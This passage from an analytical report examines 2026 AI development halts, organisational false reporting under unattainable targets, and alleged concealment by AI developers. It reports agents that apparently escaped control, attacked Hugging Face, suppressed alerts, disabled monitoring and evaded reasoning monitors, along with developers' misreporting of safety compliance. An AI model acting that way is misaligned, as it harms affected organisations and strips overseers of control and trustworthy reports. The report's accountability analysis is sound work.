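| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Regulator's order | About four weeks | Regulator's published list | EU data protection law |

The first five rows are the main halts of 2026, all decided by the developer. Two appear to have followed incidents alone. OpenAI's August halt followed both an incident and a capability threshold, while the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra followed poor test results. Anthropic's November delay followed neither an incident nor a threshold. Only one of the five halts was attributed, even in part, to a threshold the developer had published in advance.

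Even in August, the threshold's effect is hard to separate from the incident's. OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical 17 days after it took responsibility for the break-in, when carrying on as normal would have been hard to defend. If the evaluation results had arrived in June, the company might have read the same framework less strictly.

The halts with known endings were short. A short halt can be enough when a company can close the gap with known engineering work, such as isolating computers and repairing software. No developer stopped for as long as it would take to invent a missing method, though some critics consider that necessary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much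 shorter.

The developers described the effects on their work without giving figures. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would halve it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at some tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

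How much a pause sets a developer back also depends on what its rivals do. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic would have lost time but little of its competitive position. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors expected no serious damage, because a stock index was adding the company the same day, which forced some funds to buy.

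### Evidence of requirements, or of discretion

The August halt is the best evidence that written requirements work. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, long before any model came near the Critical threshold. When the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that threshold, it halted without waiting for proof and told the public within a day. Under a rule that applied only to confirmed danger, it could have continued until its tests were conclusive. The framework gave staff an agreed reason to stop even though stopping delayed an important product.

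A requirement to halt at a threshold can also give developers a reason to prepare safeguards before they reach it, so a successful requirement would result in few halts. OpenAI says it did this in 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

The main evidence that the halts were discretionary is how they ended. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop, made the repairs and decided when the repairs were good enough. In Italy, however, OpenAI had to satisfy a published list that someone else had written. The framework also did not determine the scope of the August halt, since it called for stopping development and OpenAI only slowed it.

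Anthropic's November delay is even harder for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. The delay was also older than the headlines suggested. Anthropic had included it among the risks to investors in the 26 October prospectus for its stock market listing. Five weeks later, it presented the same delay as an example of responsible leadership.

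The author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computing power for later stages, as it might have done anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a pause that was mostly fake. The legal risk and the chance of exposure make an invented delay unlikely, but they don't show that the delay set Anthropic back as much as Amodei implied.

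Products that earned money mostly kept to their schedules. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But Tech Trenches reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and so probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. If so, the company has accepted commercial losses for safety though no rule required it to.

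Developers have sometimes chosen to be more cautious than their written rules required. But outsiders can rely less on such choices than on rules, because a company that chose to stop in November can choose differently when it has less money or a closer rival. Amodei writes in his essay that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. More of the halts on record in 2026 were voluntary than required. That record includes only halts that developers announced, so it doesn't show how often a developer reached a threshold and carried on.

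## How unreachable targets lead organisations to report falsely

Some organisations have missed a target, carried on, and reported that they met it, whereas a developer that announces a halt at least admits that something isn't ready. Volkswagen's supervisors explicitly decided to deceive regulators, but false reporting can also result from many small choices by people who had no say in setting the target.

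### How false reporting starts and why it continues

Suppose a hospital has enough doctors to see 20 of every 100 new patients within two weeks. Head office sets a target of 40 and ties the manager's bonus to it. The manager can't hire more doctors, but she can pressure the clerks who record how long patients wait. The clerks can make the hospital appear to meet the target by changing the dates for another 20 of every 100 patients.

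If clerks who object to false reporting get into trouble, the others stop objecting. The hospital then appears to meet its target with the doctors it has, so head office has no reason to pay for more.

Each false report makes it harder to go back to honest ones. A year later, an honest report would show a fall from 40 patients to 20, and head office would ask what had happened the year before. If head office has raised the target to 45 in the meantime, the clerks have to change 25 records to meet it.

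### Waiting times at US veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, set a 14-day waiting-time target for new appointments before working out what resources this would take. In 2014, its own audit concluded that the target was "simply not attainable" because the hospitals had too few appointments for a growing number of patients. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) describes this audit and examines the Phoenix hospital system in detail.

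In 2013, Sharon Helman, the director of the Phoenix VA hospital, wanted it to see more than 40% of new primary care patients within 14 days. She claimed it had reached 50%, based on August's figures. Inspectors checked a sample of that month's appointments and estimated the true figure at 16%. They estimated 13% for the whole year. Helman received a pay rise and an $8,495 award after a performance review that included her claims, and the VA later took both back. Doctors' performance pay also depended partly on how soon they had appointments free.

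For new patients, the hospital measured the wait from when a clerk created the appointment, so clerks could shorten the recorded wait by holding on to the request. Staff admitted keeping printed requests in their desks for days or weeks. For other patients, the hospital measured the wait from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to be seen. Clerks would find the next free appointment, ask whether it was acceptable, and enter that day as the desired date, which reduced the recorded wait to zero. Of 79 staff whom inspectors interviewed, 30 said they had entered wrong desired dates.

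Some staff complained. In July 2013, after the director's office announced extraordinary progress, an analyst replied that it was unfair to call this a success when veterans waited weeks for someone to call them about an appointment. Participants in an ethics meeting agreed that the announcement had left out important information and recommended publishing the number of people on the waiting list, but the hospital did not do so at the time. Yet a year before the announcement, Helman herself had warned her supervisors about another VA hospital where doctors told clerks not to schedule veterans, and said she did not want an environment like that.

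The problem was national. In the VA's audit, 13% of scheduling staff said someone had told them to enter a different date from the one the patient had requested. The auditors found at least one such case at 76% of facilities. Some of the wrong dates were mistakes, because the auditors also found that the scheduling process was complicated enough to confuse clerks.

Senior officials had known about many of these practices since at least April 2010, when one official described them in a memo. Hospital directors had to certify each year that they followed the scheduling rules. They resisted signing because inspectors might later find their statements inaccurate, and in May 2013 the VA waived the requirement. The directors filled in a checklist instead, and Phoenix reported that it avoided inappropriate scheduling.

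Two Phoenix doctors, Samuel Foote and Katherine Mitchell, made the main complaints that led to the inspectors' investigation. The inspectors published interim findings on 28 May 2014, and VA Secretary Eric Shinseki resigned two days later, according to the HMP Global Learning Network. The final report identified 28 patients who had experienced clinically significant delays in care. Six of them had died, but the inspectors could not establish that the delays had caused their deaths.

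The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts. By mid-August, it reported that it had cut its electronic waiting list by 57% and made 2,713 referrals to outside providers for patients in Phoenix (Department of Veterans Affairs, 2014). These are the department's own figures, but they suggest that admitting the shortage brought help that had seemed unnecessary because of the false reports.

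### Test scores in Atlanta

Some states responded to the No Child Left Behind Act by lowering their pass marks, but educators in Atlanta gave pupils the answers or corrected their answer sheets. *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* (Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, 2011) found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools examined and identified 178 educators who took part, including 38 principals. Of the 178, 82 confessed.

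Atlanta's superintendent, Beverly Hall, set targets beyond the federal ones. Schools had to move pupils into the top category as well as get them to pass the test, and the weakest schools had to improve the most. If a school met 70% of its targets, every employee received a bonus of $50 to $2,000. Hall said she would replace principals who failed to meet their targets within three years, and she replaced 90% of principals during her tenure.

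The district based each year's target on the previous year's results. Suppose 55% of a school's pupils could pass honestly, but teachers reported 60%. If the next target was 63%, and the new pupils were no better, the teachers would have to inflate the pass rate by eight percentage points instead of five. The investigators called the cheating "a house of cards" in a passage quoted by the blog Crooks and Liars.

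The first person to report cheating to the investigators had already told his superiors, who quickly cleared the people he accused and reprimanded him. Evidence from outside the district finally exposed the cheating. Downey (2015), in *State*, recalls that the governor ordered the investigation after the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* revealed improbable increases in scores.

The state had also commissioned a scan of answer sheets from every elementary and middle school in Georgia. The scan counted answers changed from wrong to right and flagged classes whose counts were more than three standard deviations above the state average, a level few classes should reach by chance. It flagged more than a fifth of classes at 52 of Atlanta's 90 schools (58%), compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools elsewhere in Georgia (3%).

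All these schools gave the same test under the same federal law, so the law alone cannot explain why Atlanta was so different. The district's own targets and threats are a plausible explanation, although its schools also differed from the rest in many ways.

In 2010, with the press watching and state monitors in some schools, the share of suspicious classes at Atlanta's Parks Middle School fell from 89.5% to 4%. Some principals suggested that pupils had become afraid to erase answers, but that would not explain why the share rose from 3.9% to 19.4% at BEST Academy, which had no monitors. The district had moved the principal of Cook Elementary to BEST. Investigators found that he had coordinated cheating at Cook, where the share fell from 40.7% to 5% in 2010.

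In April 2015, a jury convicted 11 of 12 defendants on charges that included racketeering, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Atlanta Public Schools Cheating Scandal*. Hall died of cancer during the trial.

### Daihatsu's crash tests

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, had too little time for the tests its cars needed. In April 2023, it admitted falsifying crash test results for four models, involving 88,000 vehicles made in Thailand and Malaysia. It then commissioned an independent committee, which reported that December. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) lists 174 further irregularities across 25 categories of test, affecting 64 models and three engines. They included invented results and manipulated data. The oldest dated from 1989, but Fortune (2023) reported that they became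 more common from 2014.

The committee blamed "extreme pressure due to an excessively tight and rigid development schedule", according to the Manila Bulletin's *Toyota subsidiary to halt shipment of all models over rigged safety tests* (2023). It also blamed managers' lack of expertise and a workplace in which nobody would detect deception. According to Daily Sabah, Kaiami told reporters that staff were under intense pressure to pass crash tests on the first attempt so that the company could save money by destroying fewer cars. Engineers run crash tests partly because they cannot be sure a design will pass, but a schedule with no time for failure can be met honestly only if the design passes the first time.

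Staff also struggled to report problems to senior managers. According to CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*, Kaiami compared their working conditions to a "black box" and criticised senior managers for being too little involved with workers.

Daihatsu suspended shipments of all its models on 20 December, and officials from Japan's transport ministry raided its headquarters the next day. The company later limited the suspension to vehicles whose certification needed further work, according to Toyota Motor Philippines' *Advisory on Daihatsu Procedural Irregularity*. In February 2024, it gave the ministry a plan to prevent further irregularities.

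It is less clear how dangerous the cars were. Toyota knew of no accidents linked to the false results, and Top Gear Philippines reported that the cars had met government standards and that staff had altered reports to satisfy stricter internal ones. That account fits poorly with Toyota's notice, which describes irregularities in applications for certification. The public evidence about Daihatsu's capacity is also weaker than the evidence about the VA's, because the committee's findings about the schedule do not show how many more tests or months Daihatsu would have needed.

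### An experiment with anagrams

Laboratory experiments can show whether a goal encourages lying even when nobody fears for their job. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) asked 154 undergraduates to make as many words as they could from seven letters in one minute, and repeated this for seven rounds with different letters. They told 57 students to do their best and gave 44 a goal of nine words per round, the level of the top tenth in a pilot study. The other 53 had the same goal and could earn $2 each time they reached it.

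The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and reported on a separate, anonymous sheet whether they had made nine valid words in each round. Those who could earn money paid themselves from an envelope. Unknown to the students, the last set of letters differed for each of them, so the researchers could match every report to the original work.

| Instructions | Overstated results at least once | Claimed nine words after making eight |
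|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 15% (4 of 27 rounds) |
| Goal of nine words | 22.7% | 34% (10 of 29) |
| Goal of nine words, with $2 per success | 30.2% | 48% (16 of 33) |

Students with a goal overstated their results more often than they understated them, whereas careless counting would have produced errors in both directions. The money made no statistically significant difference. The evidence that a goal without money increases lying is fairly weak. The difference in the share of students who overstated only just passed a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, and it would have failed the more usual two-sided test.

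Students lied most when they had nearly succeeded. Those who lied about only some rounds had made an average of 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5 in the rounds they reported honestly. This seems to suggest that a wildly unrealistic target would produce less lying than one just out of reach, but people may still lie about meeting such a target because they can do it through many small falsehoods. A clerk in Phoenix changed one date at a time, and a teacher in Atlanta could correct one answer at a time.

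Schweitzer and colleagues warn that goals may have less effect where others can easily see the results. The students also had no managers to fear and no earlier lies to protect, so the experiment does not test how false reporting builds up over years. In an anagram experiment published in 2010, Cadsby, Song and Tapon found more cheating when pay depended on reaching a target than when participants were paid for each word.

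Two of the researchers later helped write *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009), which argued that managers set goals too readily and overlook the harm they can do. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, whose review of nearly 400 studies had helped make goal-setting popular, disputed the paper. In their reply, Ordóñez and colleagues compared goals to a strong medicine that can help but needs careful prescription and monitoring.

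### Cases that nobody discovered

Phoenix, Atlanta and Daihatsu are well known because investigators caught them. Many other organisations may have missed hard targets and admitted it, and others may have lied without being caught, so these cases cannot show how common either outcome is.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. After the scandal at its client Enron in 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them more closely. Suppose this scrutiny exposed old frauds at 3% of former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed them at 1% of other companies. If the two groups had cheated equally often, ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of frauds. It may have caught fewer, since even the closer scrutiny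 probably missed some.

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate from the real data was that about one third of frauds are detected. From this, they calculated that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The result depends on how fraud is measured, and four different measures gave detection rates between 29% and 52%. A 2014 draft of the paper estimated that only a quarter of frauds were detected and that one company in seven was committing fraud. Most of the accused companies settled without a court deciding whether they had intended to deceive anyone, so the estimates concern alleged fraud.

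These figures suggest that most cases of this kind of fraud remain unknown, but also that most large companies do not commit it in a given year. They do not show how often companies lie when facing unreachable targets, because the study did not record the companies' targets.

Georgia's scan avoided part of the selection problem because it covered every elementary and middle school, including those nobody suspected. It would still have missed a teacher who gave pupils the answers before they wrote anything down.

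Some organisations have openly missed hard targets, as the American railways did with train control and Navistar did in its dealings with the EPA. Both could ask for a legal alternative. The railways would also have found it hard to pretend to have installed thousands of missing antennas, whereas a clerk could change a patient's date in private.

### Conditions to check in any firm

The cases suggest five conditions that make false reporting more likely. No study reviewed here tests them together on a sample that includes honest firms, so they indicate where to look but do not prove that anyone has lied.

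| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| The target exceeds capacity | Has anyone reached it in an independently checked test? Did managers calculate the staff, time and money it would take? |
| Pay or survival depends on the reported result | Does missing a fixed line cost someone a bonus, a job or permission to sell? |
| The people under pressure control the measurement | Can they choose the test or alter the data without an outsider repeating a sample? |
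| Bad news does not reach the top | What happened to the last few people who reported a failure, and did senior managers see their reports? |
| Earlier false results raise the cost of honesty | Does last year's reported result set this year's target, and would an accurate figure now look like a sudden collapse? |

An inspector can also look for results that cluster just above the target. If 100 teams measure their products against the same target, some should narrowly miss it. Many results just above the target and almost none just below it suggest that teams are reporting near misses as passes. But honest teams could produce the same pattern if they kept improving their product until it passed and then stopped, so the inspector would need to repeat some of the tests.

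## What is known about concealment by AI developers

Several conditions that produced false reports in Phoenix and Atlanta also exist at AI companies. Developers set themselves demanding targets, run most of the tests that show whether they have met those targets, and lose money if they halt. These conditions make concealment plausible but don't show that it has happened.

No public court ruling, regulator's finding or company admission appears to establish that a leading AI developer knowingly made false statements or misleading omissions about its compliance with a safety requirement. Some lesser failures, including late reports and openly broken promises, are established because the companies admitted them or published documents that reveal them. There are also allegations that no court has tested, and the most serious of these come from the state of California.

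### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving its agents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The allegations are made "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the state believes them but has not yet proved them.

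According to the state, OpenAI knew that its models could break into computer networks and often took destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task. The state says OpenAI also knew that it had removed some of its public models' safeguards from the in-house versions before training and experimenting with them. OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

Yet OpenAI allegedly assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in test environments secure enough to hold the models. But the state says OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. In the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

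Whether this was concealment depends on whether staff noticed the signs. If they did, and the company kept promising constant oversight, it knowingly misled people. Otherwise the promises were still false, but the company didn't know it.

After the attack, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The admission helps California's case because it suggests that some employees knew about gaps in the oversight. The state would still have to show that they knew before the attack, and that the company made or repeated its assurances anyway.

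Other parts of the state's case rely on OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two of them. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Both reports support the claim that OpenAI's work was dangerous but weaken the claim that it was hiding such dangers, at least by that autumn.

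### More than 80 losses of control

The state also says that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The incidents were probably not all serious. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of separately confirmed cyberattacks.

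OpenAI therefore told a regulator something it had not told the public. This would be concealment if OpenAI already knew about the extra incidents when it published its accounts and presented those accounts as complete. But in October the company was still reviewing its models' past activity, so it may have discovered some of the incidents later.

The California Attorney General's office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state says that OpenAI replied with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. OpenAI allegedly refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* also reports the state's claim that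 the company has left "detailed questions" unanswered.

Refusing to answer a regulator may be unlawful, but it isn't concealment on the strict definition used here, because the regulator knows that information is missing. This difference can affect how quickly a regulator acts. Volkswagen's employees delayed California's air regulator for over a year with false explanations, whereas California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI less than seven weeks after the subpoena.

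OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. In the statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would continue to engage constructively with the Attorney General. He also told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical reports and independent reports.

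Pusateri is right that OpenAI's competitors have similar problems, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their models. But this is irrelevant to whether OpenAI's assurances were true, and his statement doesn't explain why the public had heard of fewer incidents than the Attorney General had.

A ruling for the state might not settle whether OpenAI concealed anything. One of the two claims, that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, concerns the danger the testing creates. The other is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court find a statement fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive. A settlement might establish even less. Truck engine makers, for example, settled in 1998 while denying that they had broken the law.

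The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The state has sued two OpenAI entities, so if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both entities, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but if the penalties were that small, only the loss of profits would matter to a company of OpenAI's size.

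### Two other lawsuits with opposite theories

Florida made a more direct accusation of concealment in June 2026, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleged that they had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about the dangers of ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2026). At least eight states have sued over harm to the chatbot's users. OpenAI responded to these suits in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

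Even if Florida proves its case, the deception would mainly be about how dangerous a product was. It would count as concealment here only if OpenAI had also misled people about whether it met a safety requirement, such as a commitment in its own policies.

Four non-profit organisations made nearly the opposite argument when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the companies "have been frank" about the risk of catastrophe and are continuing anyway. They cite a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that an AI catastrophe could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. They also allege that the companies know of no reliable way to control their models. If they are right, the companies face a feasibility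 gap and are openly continuing despite it.

Both theories could be true of the same company. An executive can say in every interview that AI might kill everyone, and the company can still hide that its latest model failed a particular test. General warnings do a developer little harm, because they apply equally to its competitors and do not require it to delay anything.

### The missing risk ratings for Astra

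In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The group had earlier accused the company over GPT-5.3-Codex. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the new claim concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to comply with the act. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the framework.

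OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes three risk tiers each for hacking, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control. It lists a fourth category, harmful manipulation, but describes no tiers for it. After publishing the framework, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not publish a tier for any of these models in any category. It did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

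The public lost little information about hacking, because the new framework's description of Tier 3 closely matches the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and readers can work out that Astra belongs in Tier 3. They cannot work out its tier for loss of control. A model reaches Tier 2 in that category if it can do complex, sustained tasks about as well as a human expert and can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when testers told it to. To publish a tier, OpenAI would have had to decide whether Astra did this reliably enough to meet the Tier 2 description.

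OpenAI told Forlini and her co-author that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. The newer document's wording leaves OpenAI some discretion. It describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory" and commits OpenAI to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". Its rules on accepting risk require OpenAI to document its justification, but they do not themselves require it to publish the tiers.

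The Midas Project has a stronger argument under SB 53 itself, which requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. OpenAI would have to argue that the assessments it published covered loss of control well enough. If OpenAI lost on all three models, it would owe at most $3 million.

OpenAI's omission looks more like an alleged breach than concealment. The Midas Project found it by comparing both frameworks with the reports on each model, all of which are public. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI rated the models but did not publish the results, or never rated them. Its statement of confidence would be concealment only if the company knew it had not complied, and there is no public evidence that it knew.

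### Promises that developers broke or reinterpreted

The Midas Project also tracks other companies' commitments. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article Gallagher wrote for the group, describes a case at Google that comes closer to concealment because it involves a specific statement that may have been false.

In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update gives a model "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations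 and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers from the timing and the jump in scores that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If she is right, the spokesperson's first answer was false, though it could have been an honest mistake by someone in the press office.

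xAI's case is more clear-cut. In August 2025, the company published a framework that forbade it to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for programming. This was a reinterpretation, and a rather bold one, but xAI did not hide the score or its reasoning. The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. A single narrow pass proves nothing, although an inspector would have good reason to repeat the test.

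OpenAI was similarly open about its narrow reading of the Preparedness Framework, which it explained in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026).

Gallagher argues that these failures result from a system in which companies write their own rules and then judge whether they have kept them. Her examples support this, but because she chose cases where something had gone wrong, they can't show how often developers keep their promises.

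### Late and voluntary disclosures

Late disclosure differs from concealment because people eventually learn the truth. The delay can still harm victims of a break-in if they could have protected themselves sooner. The table compares how several disclosures came about. The dates for the Medicare portal and for Google's intrusions come from press accounts.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it | What came before the disclosure |
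|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | Hugging Face noticed the attack |
| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | To the government, 10 September 2026 | OpenAI learned of it in August |
| Intrusions by Google's models | May 2026 | September 2026 | A press inquiry |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | First safety documentation in April 2025 | Several weeks of public use |
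| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic reviewed its own tests |
| OpenAI loses control of agents over 80 times | Dates not public | To California, by November 2026 | A state investigation |

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, so its portal handles sensitive data. If OpenAI learned of the June intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September, it waited between 10 and 40 days. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but does not require them to notify foreign governments. Even a 40-day delay would be concealment only if, during that time, OpenAI had told someone that no such intrusion had occurred, or had published a list of incidents that left it out and was presented as complete.

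Google confirmed the May intrusions only after journalists asked about them. Its truthful answer counts in its favour, but nobody can tell whether it would have disclosed them without being asked. Google disclosed the intrusions promptly if it learned about them in September, but kept quiet for about four months if it had known since May.

Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as experimental, about three weeks before it published a model card, a short document about the model's abilities and safety tests. Anyone could see that the card was missing. The delay left users and researchers without the safety results when they first needed them, but it did not mislead them about those results.

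Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July was voluntary in that no outsider had publicly accused it of the break-ins, which it found by reviewing its own tests. But OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face attack nine days earlier, and Anthropic may have expected questions about its own models soon. Some of the break-ins had also gone unnoticed since April, so even a report made soon after their discovery would have reached the affected organisations months late.

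Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that they accidentally trained on their models' reasoning. These disclosures are better evidence of candour than one from a company whose model has left traces in someone else's computer logs, because Anthropic and OpenAI had less reason to fear exposure. They do not show that either company reports all its embarrassing errors.

### What scores of kept commitments measure

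Jennifer Wang and colleagues attempted a more systematic check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned eight commitments that companies had made to the US government in 2023 into a detailed scoring guide, then graded 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

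A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its commitment. Some of the 11 companies may have had good security and said nothing because a detailed description could help attackers. Others may have had little to describe, and they would get the same score.

Studies of this kind can't detect concealment, because they depend on what companies publish. Suppose one developer admits that its safeguards failed a test, and another fails the same test but claims to have passed. The second developer would score at least as well as the first. OpenAI's high score in 2025 is therefore compatible with either side's account in the California lawsuit.

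The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers had also revised their questions, so the companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive.

### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders have found two kinds of failure in AI companies. They notice when a company doesn't publish a document it promised, as the Midas Project did with Astra's ratings. They also notice when a model does something to a computer that the developer doesn't own, as Hugging Face did. Neither kind of observation would reveal a failed test that a company left out of a report, or security weaker than it claimed.

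The absence of proven concealment would be reassuring if someone regularly checked for it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is concealing a serious failure. If outside checks would expose such a failure 80% of the time and they find nothing, the observer should lower the estimate to about 5%. If the checks would expose it only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

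No one knows how likely AI developers are to be exposed, but the chance is probably much closer to the lower figure for anything that happens entirely inside a company. Gallagher notes that no independent body settles disputes about safety frameworks before a developer releases a model. The *International AI Safety Report* found that external assessments of compliance were still limited. Dyck and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of frauds at large American companies go undetected, even though these companies must have their accounts audited every year.

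An honest company would leave the same public record as one that had successfully concealed a failure, so this argument does not show that any developer has concealed one. An observer who initially put the chance of concealment at 2% would have no reason to raise that estimate just because checks were weak. But the public record has been incomplete in at least one case. Until OpenAI answered the Attorney General's office, outsiders did not know that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

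## Audits, testing and whistleblowing that expose hidden failures

Regulators in other industries have tried to find more hidden violations by changing who checks, who pays for the checks and where they happen. Economists tested one of these changes in a randomised trial, so the evidence for it is much stronger than for the others.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to send its Pollution Control Board a yearly audit. Each factory originally hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although proper measurements at a textile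 plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the board to test a different system on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half the factories to the new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random instead of letting it choose, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings differed most from the colleges' earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

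Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but high enough to be believable.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
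| Colleges' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as compliant, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

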